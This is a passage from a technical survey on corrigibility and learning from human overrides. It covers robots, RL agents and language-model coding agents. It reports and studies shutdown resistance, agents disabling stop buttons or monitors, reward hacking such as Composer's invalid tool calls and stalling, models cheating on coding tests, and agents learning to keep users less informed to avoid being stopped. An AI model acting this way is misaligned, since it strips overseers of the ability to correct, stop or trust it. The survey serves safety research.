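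The robot has no access to these Q-values. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that a skilled person picks better actions more often, according to a fixed formula, so they can replace differences in Q-value with differences in the policy's log-probabilities. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded overrides, and the periods between them, likely under the model.

This still doesn't reward the robot for reducing future overrides, because it only fits existing records. A bigger danger is that the model mistakes a lack of overrides for approval. A person who has looked away, or who wrongly expects the robot to do well, leaves the same record as one who is satisfied. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people accurately understand the robot's policy.

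In a test of the method, a robot arm had to push an octagonal block through a tightly fitting hole. The arm started with a policy that could not complete the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods improved little. In a study with ten people, the model also predicted overrides better than an ordinary neural network did.

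### Raising the value of the person's action

Peng and colleagues' method, PVP4Real, combines imitation with learned values. On each overridden step, it moves the value of the person's action towards +1 and the value of the robot's proposal towards −1. It also applies Q-learning's update to every executed action, but without a reward:

Q(s, a) → γ max_b Q(s′, b)

The policy then learns to choose actions with high values, while an imitation term keeps it close to the person's actions.

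A wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor using only camera images within 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of human supervision. In 20 trials of each task, it avoided people walking around it 90% of the time and passed every emergency-stop test. Behaviour cloning with a similar number of human-controlled steps succeeded 45% and 60% of the time, respectively. A four-legged robot learned to follow a person. It kept up through all 20 sharp turns even though nobody had demonstrated one during training, while behaviour cloning failed every time.

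Q-learning's update does not depend on overrides when the reward comes from the task. Here the +1 and −1 labels replace the reward, and they depend on where the person steps in. Suppose the robot drives from A to B, where the person takes over and steers left. Steering left at B now has a value of about 1. With γ = 0.9, the update gives driving from A to B a value of about 0.9, even though that move led to the override. A safer route on which nobody has intervened may have a value near 0. The robot could therefore learn to seek overrides, unless the person also corrects it at A or the imitation term keeps it on the safer route.

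Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, encountered this problem with a similar method in a driving simulator. Their full method also penalizes the car for interventions, and the car reached its destination in 83% of tests. When they removed this penalty, the car drove straight for the edge of the road and never reached its destination. They explain that the car had learned to make the person take over constantly, which raised its learned values. They ran this version only once, but the result fits the update rule.

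*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) rewards the person's actions without rewarding the robot's mistakes that lead the person to take over. The robots receive a task reward for success and a bonus for each step under human control. One critic learns values from the task reward alone. A second critic adds the bonus for the current step, but takes the value of the next state from the first critic.

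Suppose the bonus is 0.5 and the robot has not yet learned to succeed, so all task values are near 0. With a single critic, the person's action is worth 0.5 and the mistake just before it is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With two critics, the mistake is worth 0. *MONA* similarly removes incentives that run through later time steps, but the two-critic method does this only for the bonus. In simulation, the two-critic version performed well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the one-critic version got worse as the bonus grew. Teegavarapu and colleagues note that a neural network still spreads some of the bonus to similar steps.

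They also used the method to improve a pretrained policy for a two-armed robot. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 tests, compared with none for the same system without the bonus. It also poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 70% of ten tests, compared with 30% without the bonus. People controlled the robot for a smaller share of training on both tasks.

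### Counting an override as a penalty

Even when a correction is the right action at the time, it can be better to avoid needing it. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake at the last moment instead of staying out of such situations. The paper's method, reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, gives a reward of −1 for the step that leads to an intervention and 0 for every other step. It needs no other reward.

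A robot arm trained this way learned to insert a peg with a 100% success rate after 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate. RLIF can also outperform its supervisor. On a simulated hopping task where a good expert scores about 100, Luo and colleagues used a supervisor that scored only about 15 when it took control. An imitation method reached 25, while RLIF reached 108. When the interventions came at random, RLIF's score fell to 75, so the timing of the interventions provided much of the useful information.

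The robot can reduce the penalty by driving better, but also by doing anything else that makes the person intervene less. Because the override is now part of the reward, Q-learning no longer ignores it, even if the engineer logs executed actions. In a causal influence diagram, P_A affects the penalty through the override, and the policy affects the override both directly and through the states the robot reaches. The diagram therefore admits both adversarial incentives.

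Suppose the only reward in the corridor task with the button is −1 for each override. An agent that takes Direct and proposes Go averages −0.5. It can score 0 either by proposing Wait or by taking Detour and pressing the button to disable the override. If the supervisor mistakenly overrides one in ten attempts to Wait, Direct averages −0.1 at best, and the agent will press the button.

### What keeps avoidance in check

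Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how badly their method can do. They compare the robot with the expert who takes over and with the reference policy used to judge it. The robot's shortfall from the best possible return is at most the smaller of theirs plus

δε / (1 − γ)

Here δ is how much worse the robot's action can be than the expert's before the supervisor usually steps in, and ε is how often the robot's choices differ from theirs. With δ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the extra shortfall is at most 5, out of a maximum return of 100. The proof requires the supervisor to judge every action in every state, so it doesn't cover robots that can hide from supervision or switch it off.

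Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, measured what happens when supervision is less complete. In one experiment, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander only if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so the lander never landed.

Pronovost and colleagues explain that RLIF cannot distinguish between policies that are equally good at avoiding intervention. Few policies avoid intervention by a strict supervisor, and nearly all of them are good, but many bad policies avoid intervention by a lenient one. Delayed interventions also make the signal less informative. In another lander experiment, with a supervisor who judged every action, RLIF landed successfully 62% of the time when the supervisor stopped it immediately and 1% when the stops came 32 steps late.

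The paper's own method, RIFT, adds a penalty for departing from an earlier policy that already contains some information about the task. It succeeded 99% of the time in both cases. That information has to be useful, though. RIFT hardly improved an earlier policy that was trained only to avoid interventions and succeeded nearly half the time.

This imitation term works well for choosing among policies that all avoid intervention, but it is a weaker defence against a robot that can disable its supervisor. In the lander experiments, the penalty per step is about 0.2 times the squared change in the robot's command, while the penalty for being stopped is 1. Commands range from −1 to 1, and changing one by 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.05. A robot that expected to be stopped could take almost 20 such steps to disable its supervisor and still incur a smaller penalty than if it were stopped. If it could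 land without being stopped, it would have no reason to disable its supervisor.

A robot can also learn to avoid stops that carry no penalty. Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty to zero but had the algorithm treat each stop as the end of the episode. Ending the episode removed all the value the lander could have gained afterwards, so it still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. They solved this by including the estimated value of the next state in the update, as if the episode had continued.

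When Li and colleagues gave their car a fixed penalty of 1 for each override, it showed another form of avoidance, staying at its starting point and never reaching its destination. They suggest that people often react late, so the penalty falls on an action that was already correcting the mistake. Their full method makes the penalty depend on how far the car's action differs from the person's, so a car that is already doing the right thing receives only a small penalty. This experiment also had only one run.

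People may be better than these simulated supervisors at noticing a robot that does nothing. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that eight people supervising simulated robot arms tended to step in when progress stalled, rather than after a single bad action. Such a supervisor would probably not leave a lander hovering. But stalled progress is a poor guide to which action was wrong, and RLIF penalises only the last step before the override. When four people supervised training on two simulated tasks, RLIF learned neither in the time available.

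Short tasks also make a robot easier to supervise. An arm inserting a peg in front of an attentive person has little opportunity to escape supervision, and the person can see whether the peg is in the hole. RLIF's success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence about a robot that works for hours out of sight. None of these experiments gave the robot a button that disabled its supervisor, so they measured only simpler kinds of avoidance. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained filters to imitate human interventions and found that an agent could learn to defeat the filters.

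### When to learn from an override

Whether a robot should learn from an override depends on why the person intervened. When the operator brings the warehouse robot in from the rain, the robot has done nothing wrong, and a penalty for each shutdown would give it another reason to stay indoors. Training it to imitate the overrides could also keep it inside. If the robot cannot detect rain and learns only from the steps the operator overrode, every outdoor example shows it going back inside.

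Pronovost and colleagues tested overrides unrelated to the lander's behaviour by stopping it at random. When these stops affected about 80% of otherwise successful landings, RIFT's success rate fell only from 99% to 92%. This suggests that RIFT can tolerate occasional mistakes by the supervisor, but the lander, unlike the warehouse robot, could not avoid the stops by staying somewhere else.

A robot should learn from an override when a person replaces a bad action with a better one, but not when the override happens for reasons outside the robot's control, such as weather, maintenance or a test of the stop button. If the robot has separate controls for stopping and steering, the log will record which kind of override took place. Engineers can then train the robot to imitate the steering corrections and leave stops out of the reward.

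Some stops follow a real mistake, such as driving too close to a pedestrian. The designer can use a distance sensor or a later review of the recording to penalise the near miss itself, whether or not anybody pressed stop. The robot would then not avoid the penalty by disabling the stop button, unless it could also interfere with the sensor or the recording.

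## Changing the goal instead of the learning rule

A safely interruptible agent has no reason to resist being stopped, but it also has no reason to plan for it. Suppose a warehouse cuts the power to its forklifts at five o'clock every day. At 4:55, a forklift can stay parked for a reward of 0, or start moving a heavy load, which takes ten minutes and earns a reward of 10. If the power goes off halfway, the load is left hanging and the reward is -20. The forklift values its actions as if the power never went off, so it starts lifting every day, however often the load has been left hanging.

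### What an indifferent agent leaves undone

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define what it takes for an off switch to protect people. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their three conditions:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down when the human tells it to.
- Vigilance: the human tells it to whenever carrying on is expected to be worse than stopping.
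- Caution: the expected value of an immediate shutdown is not negative.

Carey and Everitt proved that if all three hold, the human can expect to be no worse off with the agent than without it. The human stops the agent whenever stopping is better, and stopping does no harm on average.

Safe interruptibility helps only with obedience. The forklift violates the caution condition once its load is in the air. Vigilance depends on the human knowing what is going on, and an agent that ignores interruptions gains nothing by keeping its supervisor informed. It also has no reason to repair a broken stop button. Nayebi similarly argues that interruptibility removes some incentives around shutdown but does not make an agent honest or ensure that any agents it creates will also accept shutdown.

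Even for obedience, the guarantee applies only after endless training, and it can fail if the agent models the override as part of the world. For example, an agent in the corridor task might plan with a learned model. If the model predicts only what follows each executed action, Direct is worth 10 and the agent leaves the button alone. If the model also predicts that half of the agent's attempts to Go will turn into Wait, Direct is worth 5 and Detour 9, so the agent presses the button. The second model is more accurate, and a more capable agent is more likely to learn it.

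Defenders can reply that Orseau and Armstrong set out only to stop training from teaching an agent to avoid interruption, and that people can maintain the stop button and schedule the forklifts. The method also doesn't require anyone to write down what humans value, whereas Carey and Everitt's conditions refer to what is good for the human, which Nayebi argues makes them hard to apply. The reply is reasonable for a forklift but weaker for an agent that can affect its own maintenance or what its supervisor sees. Most work on such agents changes the agent's goal.

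### Paying the agent for what it loses

The oldest approach compensates the agent for each intervention. Suppose a robot expects a future reward of 100 from carrying boxes, and its operators want to switch it to cleaning, from which it expects 60. It would gain 40 by preventing the switch. If the operators add a one-off reward of 40 when they make the switch, it gains nothing either way. Armstrong's *Indifference and compensatory rewards* gives the general formula for a change from reward R₀ and policy π₀ to reward R₁ and policy π₁:

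compensation = V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

V is the agent's estimate of future reward. The formula also covers interruptions, which change the policy but not the reward. An off-policy agent such as Q-learning gives the same estimate whichever policy it follows, so the compensation is zero, which is why Q-learning is safely interruptible in this framework.

An evolution strategy does need compensation for being overridden. In the corridor, it loses 10 reward each time it is forced to Wait. If it receives compensation c each time, Direct is worth 5 + c/2. At c = 10, Direct is worth 10 and the agent leaves the button alone. If c is below 8, the agent presses the button. If c is above 10, the agent prefers to be overridden and will try to provoke the supervisor if it can. The designer therefore needs accurate estimates of the reward the agent would have received without the override.

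Soares and colleagues used the same idea, called utility indifference, in a 2015 paper. Their agent has one utility function for normal operation and another for shutdown, and a correction term makes the two equally attractive. They found that this agent still has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour, because it is indifferent to whether the button works.

The correction term can also create a new incentive. Suppose the agent receives, when somebody presses the button, the reward it would have expected if nobody had pressed it. Ordinary work is worth 10. The agent could instead buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 100, and arrange for somebody to press the button unless the ticket wins. Whenever nobody presses the button, the agent has won 100, so the compensation for a press is also 100. The agent therefore values this plan at 100 and prefers it to work, although the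 ticket's average winnings are 1. *All the indifference designs* describes the general weakness, which is that the agent gains by making an event rarer and more rewarding, because the calculation leaves out the event's probability.

One remedy is to calculate the compensation from a hypothetical case that the agent cannot influence, such as a random fault that disconnects the button. The ticket is then worth 1 and the agent goes back to work. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use the term "effective disbelief" for agents that behave as if a particular event could never happen. An agent that effectively disbelieves in its stop button makes no preparations for a stop, which was also the forklift's problem. In systems with several agents, those that join later could also upset the balance, as a reader of Armstrong's *Indifference: multiple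 changes, multiple agents* pointed out.

### Continuing the episode in simulation

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, let the agent keep earning reward during an interruption instead of compensating it for lost reward. When an operator presses the stop button, the software connects the agent's sensors and motors to a simulation. The agent continues its task there while the operator controls the real robot.

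In the corridor, the supervisor would make the real robot wait while the agent continues in the simulation and earns 10. Direct is then worth 10 under any of the algorithms, including evolution strategies. The designer doesn't have to calculate any compensation but must build a good simulation. If the simulated corridor gives a reward of only 7, Direct is worth 8.5 and the agent presses the button.

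Riedl and Harrison demonstrated the method in a small gridworld. In a larger system, the agent may learn to tell the simulation from reality. That would not matter to an agent that pursues only the reward signal, but one that has learned to care about real boxes would have a reason to stay out of the simulation. When the operator hands back control, the robot's memory would also describe events that never took place. Conrad and colleagues' drones flew worse after much smaller disturbances to their memory.

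### Uncertainty about what the human wants

The methods so far try to make an override irrelevant to the agent. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, make it informative. Their robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. It can carry out its plan straight away, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If U is the plan's value to the human and switching off is worth 0, these options are worth

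E[U], 0 and E[max(U, 0)]

The third expression assumes a human who allows the plan exactly when U is positive. Under this assumption, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. *The Off-Switch Game* compares this to the fact that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to its plan being worth 10 and probability 0.4 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A working off switch is therefore worth 4 to the robot, and it would give up as much as 4 to repair a broken one. None of the indifference methods gives the robot an incentive to repair the switch.

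But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting only if e is below 0.4. The robot would be wrong 40% of the time if it went ahead, so in this example it defers only to a human who errs less often than that. If the robot becomes 99% sure its plan is good, it defers only if the human errs less than 1% of the time. A completely certain robot has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human never errs.

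The argument also assumes that the agent is already trying to do what the human wants. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that nobody yet knows how to build such an agent reliably. Thorstad thinks some concern for human preferences may be enough to avert catastrophes, even if the agent's goals are otherwise imperfect. An emphatic request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, which would give such an agent a reason to comply. This depends on which imperfections the agent has. An agent that wants only paperclips would learn from the request that humans expect a disaster, but that would give it no reason to shut down.

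### No preference between short and long runs

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, looks for a condition that would keep even the paperclip agent from resisting shutdown. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show why this is difficult. Under common assumptions about rational choice, an agent that is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one stops being indifferent if either run improves slightly, and will then try to prevent its shutdown or to cause it. The compensation methods therefore have to make the two runs exactly equal in value to the agent.

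Thornley avoids the problem by dropping the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of options. People often have such gaps in their preferences. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when chocolate chips are added to the mint, even though they like mint better with the chips. Thornley wants an agent to have this kind of gap between any two runs of different lengths, while still ranking runs of the same length. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses that option, and has no preference if it chooses at random.

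An agent that decided at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous. Thornley answers that a competent agent is never certain when it will be shut down, so resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of every possible length of time before shutdown, and differ only in the probabilities. He argues that an agent with no preference between several outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as a customer who likes every flavour on a prize wheel would not bribe the ice-cream seller to tilt it. Together with POST, this implies a rule he calls Neutrality: if one option is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for some length, the agent always chooses it.

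Thornley gives this example of an agent that wants paperclips:

| | If shut down early | If shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options within each column and allows shutdown, because that yields one more paperclip in both columns.

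Neutrality protects the off switch only if resisting would reduce the agent's reward. If the route to the button led past extra paperclips, a neutral agent could take that route and press the button. Neutrality also covers only interventions that change how long the agent runs. A forced Wait in the corridor leaves the episode two steps long, so a neutral agent would compare 5 for Direct with 9 for Detour and press the button.

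Thorstad objects that the method makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five, which gives it time to collect more coins. An agent trained to satisfy POST chooses randomly between the two lengths, no matter how many coins the longer run offers. This is a real loss when the extra time is legitimate. But an agent that reliably seeks a longer run because it is more productive has the preference that Thornley wants to remove, so some of this loss seems unavoidable. The designers could reduce it by extending useful runs themselves. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the agent may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were certain. It might then spend its last minute on a project that is useful only if it keeps running.

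To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, reduce the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. The agent goes through a series of identical episodes and cannot remember its earlier choices. Its reward in episode i is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (score / best possible score for that length)

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths available. If λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the longer of two lengths in both of the first two episodes, a perfect score in the third earns 0.9 for the longer length and 1.11 for the shorter one. Because the agent cannot remember what it chose before, it does best by choosing at random.

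*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) tested this reward on neural networks. In new gridworlds, ordinary agents almost always chose the same length. Agents trained with the new reward varied their choice about as much as someone who picks one of two lengths 79% of the time and the other 21%. They also collected 74% of the coins available in the time they had, compared with 67% for ordinary PPO agents and 64% for A2C agents.

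The results for language models were weaker. In an October 2026 update, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports how four models responded when they could accept a lower score at each possible shutdown time in return for a better chance of a late shutdown. In one prompt, doing so raised the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. The models took such offers in 86% to 98% of their answers after ordinary fine-tuning, and in 66% to 93% after training with the new reward. That training moved them in the intended direction, using only examples in which the shutdown time was certain, but all four still violated Neutrality in most of their answers.

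### Scoring each plan as if the agent could refuse

*Corrigibility Transformation* converts an existing goal into one that accepts shutdown and other changes. The designer first gives the agent a free way to refuse any request that arrives through an official channel. The agent then has no reason to spend anything on blocking requests. The designer next scores every action as though the agent were going to refuse, and adds a small bonus δ for accepting:

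new reward = Q(state, action while refusing) + δ if the agent accepts

In the corridor, with δ = 1, the choices at Start have these values:

| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, refuse overrides | 10 | 10 |
| Direct, accept overrides | 5 | 11 |
| Detour, refuse overrides | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept overrides | 9 | 10 |

The agent takes Direct and accepts the override. It considers only the new reward, which it receives when it chooses an action, before anything happens, so it gains nothing by tampering with later rewards. The paper proves that when an agent has a wide enough range of actions, any goal that makes it indifferent to being cut off partway through an action must also reward the choice itself instead of its outcome.

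To learn the predictions, the agent must sometimes continue through a shutdown request during training, as Orseau and Armstrong's agents did. Another limitation is that the transformed goal discourages the agent from blocking a request only when doing so would reduce its reward. An agent that can block one without losing reward, or as a side effect of its work, has no reason to avoid doing so. The extension to agents that build other agents requires a list of the actions that would create an incorrigible one.

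The method worked well in gridworlds. On the grid where most ordinary actor-critic agents refused to shut down, none of the 64 transformed agents refused, even though they had the same early practice in refusing. In a second task, agents collected fruit and could receive a request to switch to a policy that picks only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents accepted 5% of these requests, and transformed agents accepted 98%. Agents given a large reward for accepting did so 96% of the time, but they often walked past ripe fruit to reach the fruit that would trigger a request.

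The paper also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the goal was simply to pass, the models disabled the monitor in 73% of the cases where they could. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1%. They still cheated in 92% of cases, so the transformed goal made them easier to stop but didn't make them behave better. Prompting is an easier test than training, because the model only has to follow a description of the goal.

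### Separate scores in order of priority

Nayebi doubts that any single reward can do the whole job. He proves that no reward function makes an agent meet five requirements adapted from the 2015 list in every task that has these features:

- an off action, after which the agent earns 0 forever
- a tampering action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest normal reward
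- catastrophic states that the reward function mistakenly scores above 0

If the highest normal reward is 1 per step and γ is 0.9, honest work is worth at most 10. Tampering yields more than 18 from the next step onwards. A catastrophe that gives a reward of 0.1 per step is worth 1, which is more than the 0 for switching off. The theorem applies only when the reward function is flawed and there is a way to tamper with it.

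Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that a lower priority cannot outweigh a higher one. For example, suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Acting without waiting changes the first score from 1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 20. The agent could gain at most 12 for truthfulness, 5 for side effects and 2 for the task, a total of 19, so it waits.

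In this one-step version, the agent still adds the scores into a single number. It waits because the designer has written obedience into the goal and given it enough weight. The designer also has to define waiting, truthfulness and access to the switch precisely enough to score them. Nayebi allows for scores that a system learns imperfectly. With the weights above and a side-effects constant of −0.5, the chance of a failure is at most 3.2 times the combined error in learning and planning, so a combined error of 0.01 limits that chance to 3.2%. A second extension covers longer tasks and agents that create copies. But Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever break the rules.

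The score for the off switch penalises any change in its expected availability so, taken literally, it penalises the agent for repairing the switch as much as for sabotaging it. Nayebi's five requirements leave out the 2015 request that agents repair broken safety measures.

### Comparing the methods

These methods differ most in how much the designer must specify, whether they still work once the agent understands the override, and how thoroughly researchers have tested them.

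| Method | What the designer must specify | If the agent understands the override | Tests on trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safely interruptible learning rule | Which actions the supervisor replaced | Fails if the agent plans with a model that includes the supervisor | Gridworlds |
| Compensation | The event and its exact cost to the agent | Works if the compensation is right and the agent cannot manipulate it | None in the survey below |
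| Simulated continuation | The event and a good simulation | Doubtful if the agent cares about the real world | A small gridworld |
| Uncertainty about the goal | How human decisions reflect human preferences | Depends on the agent understanding it | None in the survey below |
| POST | How long each run lasts | Designed for such agents, but covers only shutdown | Gridworlds and four language models |
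| Corrigibility transformation | The official channels for requests | Designed for such agents, if blocking requests has a cost | Gridworlds, and language models by prompt |
| Ranked scores | The switch, waiting, truthfulness and side effects | Proved for an agent that maximises the scores | Nayebi offers proofs and error bounds |

The survey in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* lists only three approaches with experimental support: safely interruptible algorithms, the corrigibility transformation and POST. According to the paper, many of the others are hard to implement with machine learning or to test on current systems.

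The learning-rule approach requires the least from the designer, who must log the right action but does not have to predict how an agent might avoid an override or assign a value to one. But it protects overrides by keeping the supervisor out of the agent's calculations, which becomes harder as agents learn better models of their surroundings. The methods that change the goal are meant to work when the agent knows about the supervisor, but they depend on training that actually instils the intended goal. The language models that kept paying to postpone shutdown show that training can fail to do this.

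A designer could combine the two approaches. *The Veto Variable* argues that any capable agent with a settled goal gains from weakening human control over it, but it exempts agents that are unsure of their goal and agents with incomplete preferences like Thornley's. Even an exempt agent could pick up a habit of avoiding overrides if its training algorithm rewarded doing so, so the choice of learning rule would still matter.

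## Language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

Many of today's agents are language models that write code, search the web and run other software. Developers often train them with policy gradients, so the earlier analysis of REINFORCE suggests what these agents could learn from a user who presses stop.

### Training on whole tasks

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to repair software. The agent reads a description of a bug, writes a command, reads the output, and continues until it submits a repair. It is rewarded only at the end, with 1 if the repaired program passes a set of tests and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty if it takes too many steps.

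The model attempts each problem ten times, and the software compares each attempt's reward R with the average of the ten:

A = (R − average reward) / standard deviation

This advantage, A, applies to every token the model wrote during the attempt, so training makes all the tokens more likely if the attempt was above average and less likely if it was below. A round of imitation training followed by this method raised the model's success rate on a standard benchmark from 11% to 39%.

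The record of an attempt also contains text that the model didn't write, such as a program's output or a user's message. Engineers usually leave this text out of the update. *Search-R1* (2025) compared training with and without this step for models that learn to use a search engine, and found that leaving out the retrieved text made training more stable and improved the results. *PiCA* (2026) expresses the rule as a factor I, which is 1 for the model's own tokens and 0 for retrieved ones. In simplified form, the update is

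w ← w + α Σ_t I_t A ∇ log π(y_t | all text before y_t)

where y_t is the token at position t. *MIMESIS* (2026) applies the same rule to conversations. The model can read the user's messages, but they don't count towards the policy update.

The log records the actions the model sampled, and a user typing "stop" is an event in the environment, so a model trained this way does not learn to imitate that user. It still learns from the stop's consequences, because A depends on how the attempt ended. As shown earlier, REINFORCE with this kind of log moves towards higher reward in the environment where overrides occur, so the model learns to avoid them when doing so increases reward.

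### A task that the user stops

Suppose a coding agent can either announce a change before making it or make the change immediately. Some users realize when they see an announcement that they no longer need the change, so users stop 60% of the episodes with an announcement and 20% of those without one. An episode scores 0 if a user stops it. Otherwise, it succeeds and scores 1.

In ten attempts, five with an announcement and five without, typically two of the announced attempts succeed and four of the others do. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so A is about 0.82 for a finished episode and −1.22 for a stopped one. The tokens of an announcement receive an average advantage of (2 × 0.82 − 3 × 1.22)/5 ≈ −0.41, and the tokens that start the change directly receive 0.41. The agent therefore learns not to announce its changes. The same update reinforces any other step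 that makes a stop less likely, whether that step improves the agent's work or only leaves the user less informed.

The effect is more direct if the stop arrives as a message that the agent can disregard. Training then reinforces disobedience, because an agent scores 1 if it carries on and finishes but 0 if it obeys.

These predictions are inferences from the update rule. None of the studies below tested them by training one language model with users stopping it and another without.

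An engineer could instead drop stopped episodes from the data or give them a neutral score, such as 0.5. The table shows the average reward for each choice, in the original case and on a harder task where only 30% of uninterrupted episodes succeed.

| Treatment of stopped episodes | Easy task: announce | Easy task: start directly | Hard task: announce | Hard task: start directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
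| Score 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Score 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Drop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Dropping the stopped episodes removes the incentive to avoid being stopped here because the stops are unrelated to the quality of the work. Giving those episodes a score of 0.5 only halves the incentive on the easy task. On the hard task, the agent learns to invite stops because 0.5 is more than the 0.3 it could expect from continuing. A score is neutral only if it equals what the agent would have scored otherwise, as in the compensation formula.

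Users also stop agents that are making mistakes. Dropping those episodes brings back the bias described earlier, in which a risky method looks better than it is because its failures are missing from the data. Scoring these episodes 0 would keep the failures in the data.

Something similar happened with Composer, a commercial coding model made by the company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The engineers originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to other software). Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The case shows that a language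 model can learn to exploit a rule for discarding data, although no person had stopped these episodes.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It made fewer and fewer edits until the engineers changed the reward. The simulated car that never left its starting point had avoided its supervisor's penalties in much the same way.

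### Unfinished episodes in practice

Most training episodes have no user who could stop them. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on training the Qwen models, the vast majority of agent training happens in controlled environments with automatic tests. The closest common equivalent to a user stopping the agent is a limit on the number of steps or the amount of text.

Engineers handle episodes that reach such a limit in different ways. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) gives them a reward of −1. *PEARL* (2026) got slightly better results from keeping cut-off failures than from dropping them. In *SWE-Master* (2026), leaving cut-off episodes out of the update caused training to collapse. Golubev and colleagues warn that discarding them biases the data and leaves the failure unpenalized, and *AgentOmnia*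 (2026) adds that doing so may encourage longer responses.

Counting a cut-off episode as a failure makes sense when the agent should learn to finish sooner. If engineers apply the same rule when users stop the agent, they create the incentive in the first row of the table. *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026) removes episodes that fail because of a fault in the environment, or gives them a neutral reward. The same exception could suit some stops by users.

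Users stop coding agents often enough to matter if developers train on real sessions. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and the researchers inspected the 50 lowest-rated sessions. In many of these, the user had interrupted and ended the session before the agent delivered anything useful. The paper suggests that such ratings could help train reward models, but a reward model trained on them would probably give a low score to sessions that users stopped early, even when the agent had done nothing wrong.

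*The Verification Horizon* already uses people's replies for training. A language model labelled more than 500,000 rounds of conversation between software engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of the replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. Because praise is so rare, an agent trained on these labels has more to gain from avoiding complaints than from earning approval. The labels also record whether each complaint was fair, which might help engineers distinguish justified stops from unjustified ones if the user gives a reason.

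When a user stops a coding agent's session, engineers could also let the agent finish in a copy of the files and score the result there, much as the robot continued its task in simulation. The stop would then not affect the score. This option is harder to provide for robots. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. However, automatic tests might approve work that the user had good reason to stop.

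### How models respond to shutdown requests

Palisade Research ran the best-known shutdown test. In Thorstad's account, thirteen models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only after an instruction that shutdown had priority over everything else.

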